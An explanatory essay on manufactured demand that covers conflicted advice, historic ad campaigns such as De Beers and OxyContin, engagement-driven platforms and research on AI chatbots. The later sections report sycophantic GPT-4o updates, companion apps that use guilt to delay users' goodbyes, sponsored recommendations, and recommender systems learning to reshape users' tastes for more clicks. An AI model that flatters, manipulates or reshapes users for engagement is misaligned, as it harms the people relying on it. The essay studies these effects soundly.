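Liability would help if the service misread the lease, but it would do little about a competent review that she didn't need. Liability can also bias advice. In an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital, Chen, Li and colleagues (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026) gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 percent of the time. The researchers attribute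 this difference to developers' fear of lawsuits, since developers could be blamed for a harmful drug, while patients and hospitals pay for needless tests.

The same trial suggests that AI can provide a useful second opinion. Only 17 percent of the patients offered the chatbot used it, yet offering it reduced the share of visits ending in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 percent. The effect was largest among the doctors who prescribed most heavily, which is consistent with better-informed patients resisting inducement. But testing rose by 2.7 points, from 23 percent, and total spending didn't change. Chen and colleagues could not determine whether patients were better off, and earlier studies of well-informed patients differ on how much their knowledge reduces overtreatment. If the chatbot's owner also sold diagnostic tests, the advice would look very much like supplier-induced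 demand.

Users of AI services can get a cheap second opinion, which Roemer's patients could not. A second opinion is much less useful if both advisers run on the same model or earn commission from the same seller.

*Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) points out that online shopping sites that charge sellers a percentage of the price earn more when customers choose more expensive versions of a product. Buyers can sometimes protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), doing so cut the rate at which ten open-source models recommended a sponsored flight from 46.9 percent to 1.0 percent. But flights are easy to compare by price and time, and a table comparing contract reviews would not tell a tenant whether she needs a review at all.

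Charging a flat fee would stop the legal service from earning more with each extra review, but it could lead the service to do too few. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) models AI care with human checks. Providers paid for each check favour more checks than patients would buy, while those paid a fixed amount per case favour too few. Removing the profit does not guarantee restraint either. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), AI clinicians with nothing to sell gave in to simulated patients' requests for CT scans 44 percent of the time.

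Repeat business is a weak check if the company measures success by sales. *TourMart* (2026) explains that travel platforms typically test a new message by whether more people book. A message that steers travellers to a worse hotel with a higher commission can do as well on this test as one that finds them a better hotel, so the company may not know which kind it has built.

A developer that does notice its assistant overselling can retrain it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that retraining leaves the conflict of interest in place, because the same developer still profits from engagement and still decides how the assistant behaves. In the garage example, this would be like correcting one mechanic's advice while still paying a bonus for major repairs.

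## How far have advertising campaigns created mass demand?

An advertising campaign can reach millions of people at once, whereas a surgeon or mechanic who oversells misleads one customer at a time. If campaigns can reliably create wants on that scale, Galbraith's worry about created wants applies to much of the economy. The most famous campaigns suggest they can, but studies of ordinary advertising mostly find small effects.

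A successful advertising campaign for recovery boots, for example, can do three different things. It may persuade a runner who was already going to buy boots to choose one brand over another, which doesn't add to the total demand for boots. It may persuade runners who would have bought nothing to buy a pair, which increases total demand. Or it may help to establish a custom, so that runners expect one another to own boots and feel awkward without them. A custom can keep increasing demand after the advertising stops.

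### Torches of Freedom

In 1929, the publicist Edward Bernays was working for the American Tobacco Company, which wanted more women to smoke. According to American Heritage, he consulted the psychoanalyst A. A. Brill, who said some women saw cigarettes as symbols of freedom. Bernays then enlisted the feminist Ruth Hale and arranged for ten young women to light their "torches of freedom" on Fifth Avenue during New York's Easter parade.

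Marketing textbooks still credit Edward Bernays's 1929 "Torches of Freedom" march with starting a national debate and prompting emancipated women to smoke in public. History Today's *Edward Bernays* describes these claims as doubtful because they rest largely on what Bernays said about himself. Murphree (2015), in *Edward Bernays's 1929 "Torches of Freedom" march*, checked his story against newspapers of the time and found that the march got significant coverage, but that it was much less celebratory than he claimed. Some reporters suspected a publicity stunt or wrote that the smokers had attracted little attention. Others presented the march as a campaign by emancipated women, without naming Bernays or American Tobacco.

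Even glowing coverage would not show that the march increased cigarette sales. A historian would need evidence that smoking among women grew faster after Easter 1929 than before, preferably in the places where the story got the most attention. Bernays may also have publicised a change that was already well under way. Brill had told him that more women were now doing the same work as men, and that some women already associated cigarettes with freedom.

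### Diamond engagement rings

Diamond prices in Europe collapsed during the Depression. *Have You Ever Tried to Sell a Diamond?* (Epstein, 1982) explains that De Beers, the company behind the international diamond cartel, saw little chance of restoring public confidence in diamonds there, so it turned to the United States. In 1938, Harry Oppenheimer, the son of De Beers' chairman, travelled to New York to meet the president of the advertising agency N. W. Ayer.

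By 1941, Ayer was reporting that American diamond sales had risen by 55 percent in three years, reversing an earlier decline. Boing Boing's *1982 Atlantic article on the De Beers diamond cartel* (2006) quotes the agency's 1947 plan, which treated the task as "a problem in mass psychology" and aimed to make the diamond engagement ring a psychological necessity. Ayer wanted to influence about 70 million people aged 15 and over, and arranged for lecturers to visit high schools.

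The 55 percent figure comes from Epstein, but he was relaying what the agency had told its paying client. The timing also makes Ayer look more effective, because the American economy was in recession in 1938 and growing rapidly by 1941, when people could afford more luxuries of every kind. Ayer didn't invent the custom of the diamond ring either, since the 1947 plan was to "strengthen the tradition."

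Japan is a better candidate for a custom that advertising created. De Beers began a campaign there in the mid-1960s with another agency, J. Walter Thompson. According to an extract from Epstein's account in LittleSis, a database of business and political connections, the diamond market was worth a billion dollars a year within ten years, in a country whose marriage customs had survived industrialisation and the American occupation. But Japanese incomes were rising very quickly, and Western fashions were spreading without De Beers's help. Germany and Brazil were also prime targets of the campaign, so a fair assessment would have to include the results there. The advertising probably contributed to demand in Japan, but these figures cannot show how much.

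### Infant formula

In the 1960s, sales of infant formula began to fall in rich countries as birth rates dropped and more parents came to see breastfeeding as healthy. Manufacturers looked for new customers in poorer countries. They presented formula as scientific and prestigious and, falsely, as more nutritious than breast milk. Critics accused Nestlé, the largest manufacturer, of supplying maternity wards with free or cheap formula and of using "milk nurses", saleswomen in nurses' uniforms, to encourage new mothers to use it. In its 1969 annual report, Nestlé said mothers were easier to reach in maternity hospitals because medical staff were likely to influence what they fed their babies.

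Unlike most free samples, free formula can create a need for later purchases. A mother who feeds it to her newborn may stop producing enough milk, and she then has to keep buying a substitute. In Chile, the share of children who were breastfed fell from 90 percent in 1960 to 10 percent in 1968, after formula arrived, but comparing two dates cannot separate the effect of marketing from the effects of other changes in mothers' lives. Some mothers had good reasons to use formula, such as a job away from home.

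In *Mortality from Nestlé's Marketing of Infant Formula in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, Anttila-Hughes, Fernald and colleagues (2018) looked for effects on mortality in records of 2.6 million births across 38 countries. They compared children born to the same mother before and after Nestlé entered their country's formula market. They then compared that difference with the difference between siblings born over the same period in countries Nestlé had not entered.

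The latest version of the study, from 2025, finds that in households with unclean water, infant deaths rose by 19.4 per thousand births, or 27 percent, after Nestlé arrived. In households with clean water, the estimated rise was 3.6 per thousand, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The obvious explanation is that families mixed formula powder with contaminated water, since a cause that harmed all children when Nestlé arrived would have raised deaths in both groups. The researchers estimate that there were about 212,000 additional deaths in 1981, with a plausible range of 114,000 to 310,000.

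The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* quotes an earlier version of the study, which used a different set of countries and estimated 9.4 additional deaths per thousand births among mothers without clean water. That estimate has since doubled. The American Council on Science and Health's *A 40-Year Controversy* dismissed an earlier version as "advocacy disguised as science" that relied on unwarranted assumptions.

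The study is indirect evidence about advertising because it measures the effect of Nestlé's entry into a market, not of its marketing. The surveys also didn't record what most of the older siblings ate, so the researchers couldn't trace the change in feeding within families. They did find that the share of the youngest infants who received formula or other milks alongside breast milk was 5.7 percentage points higher in countries where Nestlé sold formula.

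Nestlé agreed in 1984 to follow an international marketing code. When Anttila-Hughes and colleagues looked only at markets Nestlé entered after that, they still found 12.4 additional deaths per thousand births in households with unclean water. Either Nestlé kept marketing much as before, as campaigners allege, or formula could attract many buyers without the most aggressive methods.

### OxyContin

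The evidence is better for OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller that the American company Purdue Pharma launched in 1996, because Purdue had reason to market it harder in some states than in others. Its sales representatives visited family doctors and urged them to prescribe the drug for long-term pain not caused by cancer, for which doctors had seldom used opioids. The company claimed that OxyContin was less open to abuse than other opioids. It also claimed that much less than 1 percent of users became addicted, relying heavily on a 100-word letter to a medical journal. Revenue from the drug rose from $48 million in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 2000.

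Five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) made doctors write prescriptions for drugs like OxyContin on triplicate forms, with one copy going to a state agency. Doctors found the forms a nuisance and disliked the thought of officials questioning their decisions. In Purdue's focus groups before the launch, doctors in these states showed little interest in OxyContin, and the company's researchers advised promoting it only in other states.

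For *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2021), Alpert, Evans and colleagues obtained these documents through public-records requests and compared the two groups of states. In 2000, states without triplicate programs received more than two and a half times as much OxyContin per person as the triplicate states. Before the drug's launch, overdose deaths were more common in the triplicate states, but the trend was similar in both groups. After the launch, deaths rose much faster in the states without triplicate programs.

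The researchers estimated the effect by subtracting the change in the death rate in the triplicate states from the change in the other states. The result was 1.3 additional overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people in 1996–2000, 4.5 in 2001–2010 and 7.8 in 2011–2017. They calculated that if the other states had also required triplicate forms when OxyContin arrived, those states would have had 34 percent fewer overdose deaths over the whole period, and 45 percent fewer from opioids.

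Several rival explanations fit the facts poorly. Distribution per person of hydrocodone, an opioid that the triplicate rules mostly did not cover, was nearly identical in states with and without the forms. It should have been lower in the triplicate states if their doctors had been more cautious about painkillers in general. Suicides and alcohol-related liver deaths did not follow the same pattern as overdose deaths, as they should have if growing despair had been the cause. A lingering medical culture doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Indiana and Michigan had abolished their triplicate forms in 1994, two years before the launch, and their overdose deaths then rose much as they did in states that had never used the forms.

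Alpert and colleagues had no state-by-state figures for marketing at OxyContin's launch in 1996. Their earliest usable figures cover 2013 to 2016, when Purdue's payments to doctors for promoting the drug were 44 to 71 percent higher per person in states without triplicate programmes. The triplicate forms also discouraged doctors directly, so some of the gap would probably have opened even if Purdue had marketed equally everywhere. Because the gap kept growing after the last triplicate programme ended in 2004, the researchers attribute its persistence to marketing, but people already dependent on opioids could also have kept it growing. The study is therefore strong evidence that the drug and its marketing together created a great deal of demand, but weaker evidence about the marketing alone.

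### Why famous successes mislead

People remember these campaigns because something large happened afterwards. Suppose companies run 1,000 campaigns that have no effect, and over three years sales of one product in fifty rise by 50 percent for unrelated reasons. Twenty agencies can then truthfully report that sales rose by half after their campaign. Those agencies will tell the story for years, and hardly anyone will hear about the other 980 campaigns.

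Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2019), in *Generalizable and Robust TV Advertising Effects*, note that no single case study can show what advertising generally does. Averaging many published studies doesn't necessarily help, because researchers and journals may have discarded disappointing results.

The people who tell these stories also have reasons to exaggerate. Agencies win clients by describing their past successes, and Bernays was in effect advertising himself. Trinity College's account of the march raises the possibility that his own publicity created the march's reputation as a great victory for cigarette sales. Critics of advertising have a reason to accept such claims too, because a campaign that transformed society makes a better warning than one that barely worked. Drilled's *Edward Bernays*, though critical of him, agrees that he "fundamentally changed many aspects of American society".

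Estimates of the harm can be inflated too. One expert at a 1978 US Senate hearing attributed 10 million infant deaths a year to the introduction of infant formula. Other officials later suggested up to a million. Nestlé then had about 40 percent of the world market, so the 212,000 deaths that Anttila-Hughes and colleagues attribute to its formula in 1981 fit the lower figure but not the higher one.

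### What ordinary advertising does

To find out what advertising usually achieves, researchers need to study campaigns chosen without regard to whether they worked. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) covers 288 of the 500 best-selling brands in American shops, those that the researchers could match to records of television advertising from 2010 to 2014. Companies buy most television advertising in bulk and well in advance, so the amount that a city receives in a particular week is partly accidental. The researchers used this accidental variation to estimate how advertising affects sales, after allowing for prices, seasons, differences between shops and national trends.

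They expressed the effect as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales divided by the percentage change in advertising that caused it:

E = (ΔQ / Q) ÷ (ΔA / A)

The median elasticity of quantity sold with respect to advertising was 0.014, counting both immediate and later sales, so 10 percent more advertising would raise a typical brand's sales by about 0.14 percent. Two-thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

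Suppose a brand has annual sales of $341 million and spends $10.5 million on television advertising, the medians in the study. It increases that spending by 10 percent, or $1.05 million, and earns 30 cents on each additional dollar of sales. The table shows how the result depends on the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Extra sales | Extra profit before paying for the ads | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
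| 0.014 (median brand, 2010–2014) | $0.48 million | $0.14 million | −$0.91 million |
| 0.05 (average in experiments from the 1980s) | $1.71 million | $0.51 million | −$0.54 million |
| 0.15 (roughly the average in older reviews) | $5.12 million | $1.53 million | +$0.48 million |

A manager who trusted the older reviews would expect to make money from the extra advertising, but at the median elasticity the brand would recover only 14 cents of each dollar it spent. Shapiro and colleagues concluded that more than 80 percent of the brands were spending too much at the margin. To explain this, they suggest that managers have misplaced confidence in advertising and that some fear for their careers if anyone shows that their campaigns lost money.

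At a 30 percent profit margin, about a third of the brands appeared to be better off with their actual advertising than with none, though the result was statistically clear for only 12 percent. AdExchanger's *How Often Does Advertising Really Pay Off*, a trade-press article, adds that advertising may let a brand charge more by making its buyers less sensitive to price. The study did not count that benefit to the firm, which worried Dixit and Norman.

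Search engine advertising has been similarly disappointing. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015) ran large experiments at eBay, which was paying for links at the top of search results. Advertisements had no measurable short-term benefit when people searched for eBay by name, since they were already looking for the site. Other search advertisements did attract new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on regular customers who would have bought anyway.

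### Why the effect is hard to measure

Small effects can still be profitable, and they are extremely difficult to detect. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analysed 25 online experiments with large American retailers and financial firms. In their representative retail campaign, the advertising cost 14 cents per person. To earn a 25 percent return at a 50 percent profit margin, it had to raise sales by 35 cents per person, which was 5 percent of the $7 average.

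The difficulty is that most people buy nothing in a given fortnight while a few spend a lot, which gives individual sales a standard deviation of $75. If an experiment has N people in each of two equal groups, the typical error in the difference between their average sales is

σ × √(2/N)

where σ is the standard deviation. With a million people in each group, the error is about 11 cents, so an effect of 35 cents stands out. With 100,000 in each group, it is about 34 cents. An experiment of that size would usually fail to show that this very profitable campaign had any effect. In the published version of their work, Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, report that the median experiment left a range of uncertainty more than 100 percentage points wide around the return on the money spent.

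Studies without random assignment face a further problem, because advertisers target people who are already likely to buy. If an advertisement costs half a cent to show and each additional sale earns $30, it breaks even by persuading one viewer in 6,000. If the people who see it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than those who don't, a naive comparison will show a difference 600 times larger than the true effect, and an advertising agency may sincerely believe that figure.

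### Brands, categories and customs

The studies behind these small average effects measure sales of a single brand rather than total demand for a product, so they don't show that the famous campaigns failed. Suppose ten firms each sell 100,000 pairs of recovery boots, and one of them gains 1,000 buyers through a campaign. A study of that brand will show a 1 percent rise whether the buyers came from rival brands or had never considered buying boots. If they came from rivals, total demand hasn't changed. If all ten firms run equally good campaigns and only take buyers from one another, each may find its own advertising effective while the category stays the same size.

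Shapiro and colleagues also estimated how advertising by each brand's leading competitor affected the brand's sales. The estimates centred on zero but varied widely, which suggests that rivals' advertising takes customers away in some markets and brings new ones into the category in others. But most of the brands sold established products, such as soft drinks, that nearly every American already knew, so their campaigns had little room to create demand for a new kind of product.

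Their method would also miss a custom that advertising had created. It follows the effects of advertising for only a year, and it removes national trends in demand because something other than advertising might have caused them. If years of national advertising taught Americans to expect a diamond ring, most of the resulting rise in sales would look like a national trend, and the method would remove it. The small elasticities are good evidence that not every commercial creates a new want, but they are weak evidence of what De Beers achieved over several decades.

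De Beers also had an unusually strong incentive to enlarge its market. A firm that sells a tenth of all recovery boots pays the full cost of persuading people that they need boots, but its rivals will probably make most of the new sales. De Beers dominated the supply of diamonds, so it would profit from almost any new custom of buying them. Purdue and Nestlé had a similar incentive, because Purdue's patents kept generic copies of OxyContin largely off the market and Nestlé was by far the largest seller of formula.

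The three campaigns with the largest apparent effects, for diamonds, formula and OxyContin, also reached people through someone they trusted. OxyContin reached patients through their doctors, formula reached new mothers through hospital staff, and De Beers sent lecturers into schools. A doctor who believes a salesman's claims can sincerely repeat them to hundreds of patients, most of whom can't check them. Purdue took advantage of this by directing its sales visits to the doctors who already prescribed the most. An AI assistant that millions of people consult about their health or money could be in a similar position.

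Dependence can sustain demand without further persuasion. Formula could leave a mother unable to return to breastfeeding, and opioids are addictive. When Purdue replaced OxyContin in 2010 with a version that was harder to abuse, many users turned to heroin, and later to supplies that dealers had mixed with fentanyl. The demand OxyContin had helped create outlasted the original pill and benefited sellers who had not paid for its marketing.

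A custom can make a diamond ring hard to go without, even though it isn't addictive. Once most couples expect a ring, a man who doesn't buy one may seem stingy or uncommitted, even if neither he nor his fiancée cares about diamonds. Hayek argued against Galbraith that people learn more from their neighbours' example than from any producer, but a producer that establishes a custom gets the neighbours to do much of its persuading.

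These shared features are only suggestive, since many forgotten campaigns may also have courted doctors or tried to start customs. The evidence is strongest for trusted intermediaries, because the triplicate forms made doctors in some states more reluctant than doctors elsewhere to prescribe the same drug. Four years after the launch, those states received less than half as much OxyContin per person as other states.

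## Why can a service that people keep using fail to serve them?

Nestlé and Purdue earned money when someone bought their products. A social media platform that charges its users nothing earns money mainly from advertisers, so its income depends on how long people use it. If a platform earns one cent per advertisement and shows one every two minutes, an hour of use brings in 30 cents, whether the user spent it learning to cook or arguing with strangers. Companies call this measured use "engagement", which includes clicks, time spent and return visits.

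A company can learn something about what people want from their engagement, since people tend to leave a service that bores them, but what it learns depends on how it measures engagement. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube began favouring videos that kept people watching over those they were most likely to click. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe two explanations for the change. One is that misleading titles attract clicks but soon lose viewers, so watch time may be a better guide to what people like. The other is that longer sessions leave more room for advertisements. Both explanations may be true, but the change helped viewers only if the videos they watch longest are the ones they value most.

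### Chips and salad

A service can fail its users even when the company behind it cares only about their happiness. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest wanted more, because people are less likely to eat salad on impulse.

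In their model, a person has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the considered side's preferences count as what the person really wants. The person views one item after another. Each is worth v on average to the considered side until it has had enough, and after each item there is a chance q that it still wants more. Viewing an item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the person moves on to the next one without thinking about whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness". The expected benefit of a visit, S, and its expected length, T, are

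S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit that the person wanted, and the second covers the part after they had had enough. If S would be negative, the considered side doesn't open the app.

Suppose an app offers cooking lessons and comic clips. Both are worth 2 per item, the person's time is worth 1 per item, and q is 0.8, so the person wants five items on average. But the clips are harder to stop watching.

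| | Cooking lessons | Comic clips |
|---|---|---|
| Moreishness (p) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Items the person wanted | 5 | 5 |
| Items watched after that | 0.25 | 4 |
| Length of visit (T) | 5.25 | 9 |
| Benefit of visit (S) | 4.75 | 1 |

A platform that looks only at the length of visits will conclude that people prefer the clips. If it then makes the clips harder to stop watching, visits will grow to ten items, at which point the person gains nothing from visiting. If it goes any further, the person quits, so engagement rises steadily and then falls to zero. This may be why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

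Moreish content isn't always bad. If the more gripping clips are also funnier, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while, and the platform can't tell from the length of visits when they start to diverge. The model also assumes that what a user's considered side prefers is what is good for the user, although someone who meant to spend the evening on paperwork and laughed at clips instead may have no regrets. It also assumes that tastes are fixed, so it doesn't cover algorithms that learn to change what users want.

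### How much use is unwanted?

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on five social media services and in web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid some of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from this time. The paid group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that some of their earlier use had been habit.

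Other participants could set daily limits, which the app enforced. In this group, 89 percent set limits, and use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks. People who always stopped when they meant to would have no reason to pay for this.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 percent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22 percent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 percent. The researchers guided participants through choosing their limits, so adding such a feature to a phone without that guidance would probably do less. But short video feeds have grown enormously since 2020 and may be harder to stop watching.

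The harm from this overuse seems modest. Paying people to cut back improved a general measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, with no clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across all American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to Americans beyond what they pay. By these figures, people use social media more than they would like and are still much better off with it.

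### Paying for everyone to stop

Such estimates usually rest on how much people would have to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else keeps using it. But people may stay on a platform partly to avoid being the only one to leave. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, tried to measure this effect with more than 1,000 American college students.

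TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to leave for four weeks on their own, and Instagram users wanted $47. The researchers also asked about an arrangement in which all the participating students at their university, themselves included, would leave together. Far from needing compensation, the average TikTok user would pay $24 for this, and the average Instagram user would pay $6. The full paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), relates the two valuations as follows:

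value of staying while others stay = value of the platform's existence − well-being of a non-user among users

Both terms on the right are measured against a world without the platform. For TikTok, 55 = −24 − (−79), so the average user would be $79 worse off as the only person on campus not using TikTok than on a campus where nobody used it. Among users who wished the platforms away, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying. The platform makes life worse for people who don't use it, as the expectation of a diamond ring does for people who go without one. A company can therefore raise demand by making life more unpleasant for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the green bubbles that mark messages from Android phones on an iPhone.

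The exact figures are uncertain. The mass departure would happen only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45 percent. Only around half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part, and people willing to consider quitting may like the platforms less than others do. The valuations implied that 60 percent of TikTok users would rather be without it on their campus for four weeks, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. Students put a positive value on the existence of map apps, so a general dislike of technology doesn't explain the results. Even the lower figure means that a third of TikTok's users in the study were using something they wished did not exist, and judging satisfaction by usage would class them as satisfied.

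### Ranking posts by engagement

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared an engagement ranking with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm picked, and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of these tweets in random order.

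Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political choices less, by 0.18. The political tweets it chose were much angrier than those in the chronological feed, and its choices left users feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people wanted in general, but a poor one to what they wanted to read about politics. Ranking the same tweets by users' own ratings reduced the hostility, though mostly by removing tweets from those opponents.

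It is less clear that feeds change anyone's opinions. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Guess and others, which found that the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. An experiment like this would miss slower effects, such as writers learning to post angrier material because it spreads further. Still, it is evidence against the idea that feeds easily change their users' politics, though a feed can waste people's time without changing their opinions.

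### Flattery

A service that relies on what users say they like, rather than how long they stay, can also fail them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company began a full withdrawal three days after completing the release, and admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

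Drexler relied on this sort of feedback to keep new services in line with what people want, but flattery can affect the judgement of the person giving it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than those who got a franker one, and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher and were more willing to use it again. The researchers measured intentions, not what people later did, and some participants may have been in the right. But a user who hears only that she was right is unlikely to notice that the advice was bad.

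### Delayed goodbyes and dependence

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly on six of these apps and then said goodbye, 200 times on each. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies to the goodbyes used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to delay the user's exit. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

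The researchers then tested these tactics on 1,161 American adults, who had to chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot replied that it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98. Curiosity, not enjoyment, explained much of the difference. Across all the tactics, three-quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave.

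In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they made some versions warm and personal and others cool and formal. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet the warm versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future, with no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health.

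This looks a little like the harmful habits that Stigler and Becker described, in which people consume more while enjoying it less. About 23 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, but 45 percent came to both want it more and like it more. The chatbot's warmth explains only a small part of the 23 percent. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cool one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

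General-purpose assistants can have similar effects. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) reports on a study in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those who discussed personal matters, the preference for confiding in a human fell by 10.3 percent and the preference for confiding in an AI rose by 11.6 percent, while preferences hardly changed among those who discussed impersonal topics. These are stated preferences. Some people may also be right to prefer the chatbot, such as those with unsympathetic relatives.

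It is also hard to tell whether dependence causes isolation or results from it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companion users, found that emotional dependence often occurred alongside what the researchers call relational harm. But one participant was sad that there seemed to be no one but an AI to confide in, which suggests that the loneliness may have come first.

### Do subscriptions solve the problem?

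If a company charges a flat monthly fee, an extra hour of use adds to its computing costs but not its revenue, so the company has less reason to prolong each visit. Charging also makes people consider whether the service as a whole is worth having. In the earlier example, a person should be willing to pay up to 4.75 for a visit to the cooking lessons but only 1 for a visit to the clips, the reverse of how the two rank by length of visit.

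But a subscription company still loses money when customers leave. De Freitas and colleagues point out that advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases all reward companies for keeping users engaged. In their audit, 43 percent of replies to a goodbye were manipulative on the three companion apps that carried advertisements, compared with 29 percent on Replika and Character.ai, which sold premium features but carried no advertisements. Five apps are too few to show that advertising made the difference, especially since Chai, which had advertisements, had the lowest rate of the five. But Replika and Character.ai do show that an app can pressure people to stay without selling their attention to advertisers.

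Cruder tactics may drive customers away. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app, and needy or coercive messages had the strongest effect. The message that kept people longest hinted at one more thing to say and was neither needy nor coercive, so a company that dropped only its most unpopular messages could keep its most effective one.

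When a service is hard to leave, people's willingness to pay for it is also a poor sign that it benefits them. A student who would have to be paid $55 to quit TikTok while others stayed might well pay a monthly fee to keep using it, even while wishing that nobody used it. Someone who has come to want an AI companion more but enjoy it less may also keep renewing their subscription. Charging for subscriptions removes much of a company's incentive to make visits longer, but the company can still profit by making its service hard to give up.

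## Can an AI system learn to change what people want without being told to?

A company that wants people to keep using its service can train an AI system to increase clicks or return visits, and the system may find methods that nobody at the company thought of. One such method is to change users' tastes, a possibility that Kleinberg's model of chips and salad left out.

Suppose a video app shows the runner ten clips each evening. He clicks on 50 percent of the clips about running technique, but at first only 20 percent of the clips about running gear. After three gear clips, he becomes interested and clicks on 80 percent of the rest. Ten technique clips get 5 clicks on average, while ten gear clips get 3 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.2.

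With reinforcement learning, the app tries different sequences of clips, counts the clicks that follow, and becomes more likely to repeat the sequences that got more clicks. If it counts clicks over the whole evening, it will learn to show gear. It can learn this without having a concept of taste or being told to change the man's tastes, because a click counts the same whether the app matched his existing tastes or changed them.

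A system that counts only the next click will instead keep showing the man technique clips, because he has a 50 percent chance of clicking on one and only a 20 percent chance of clicking on a gear clip. He therefore never develops a taste for gear clips. This seems to favour Drexler's bounded services.

### Short-sighted systems

Limiting a system to short-term goals is less of a safeguard than it appears. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that improve their results by changing the people they serve. Suppose a news recommender correctly predicts 90 percent of clicks by 100 committed partisans but only 60 percent of clicks by 100 moderates, for an average of 75 percent. If its recommendations drive the moderates away, the average rises to 90 percent, although its predictions are no better and no reader has changed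 their mind.

A system that learns only from immediate results might still learn to change what people want, even though the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of learning with a simple game in which a learner that invests loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Most learners that learned only from the current round's score almost never invested, as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop of training, which ran several learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the learners then often invested. Each one still learned only from the current round's score, but those that had invested earlier were receiving the extra points when the outer loop compared scores.

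One standard learning method kept investing in three of five runs even without an outer loop, because it attributed the benefits of its previous choice to its current one. In a simulated news service, the outer loop made predictions more accurate but also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Krueger and colleagues built both kinds of influence into the simulation, so their results show that a training method can exploit such influence but don't measure how strong it is in real life.

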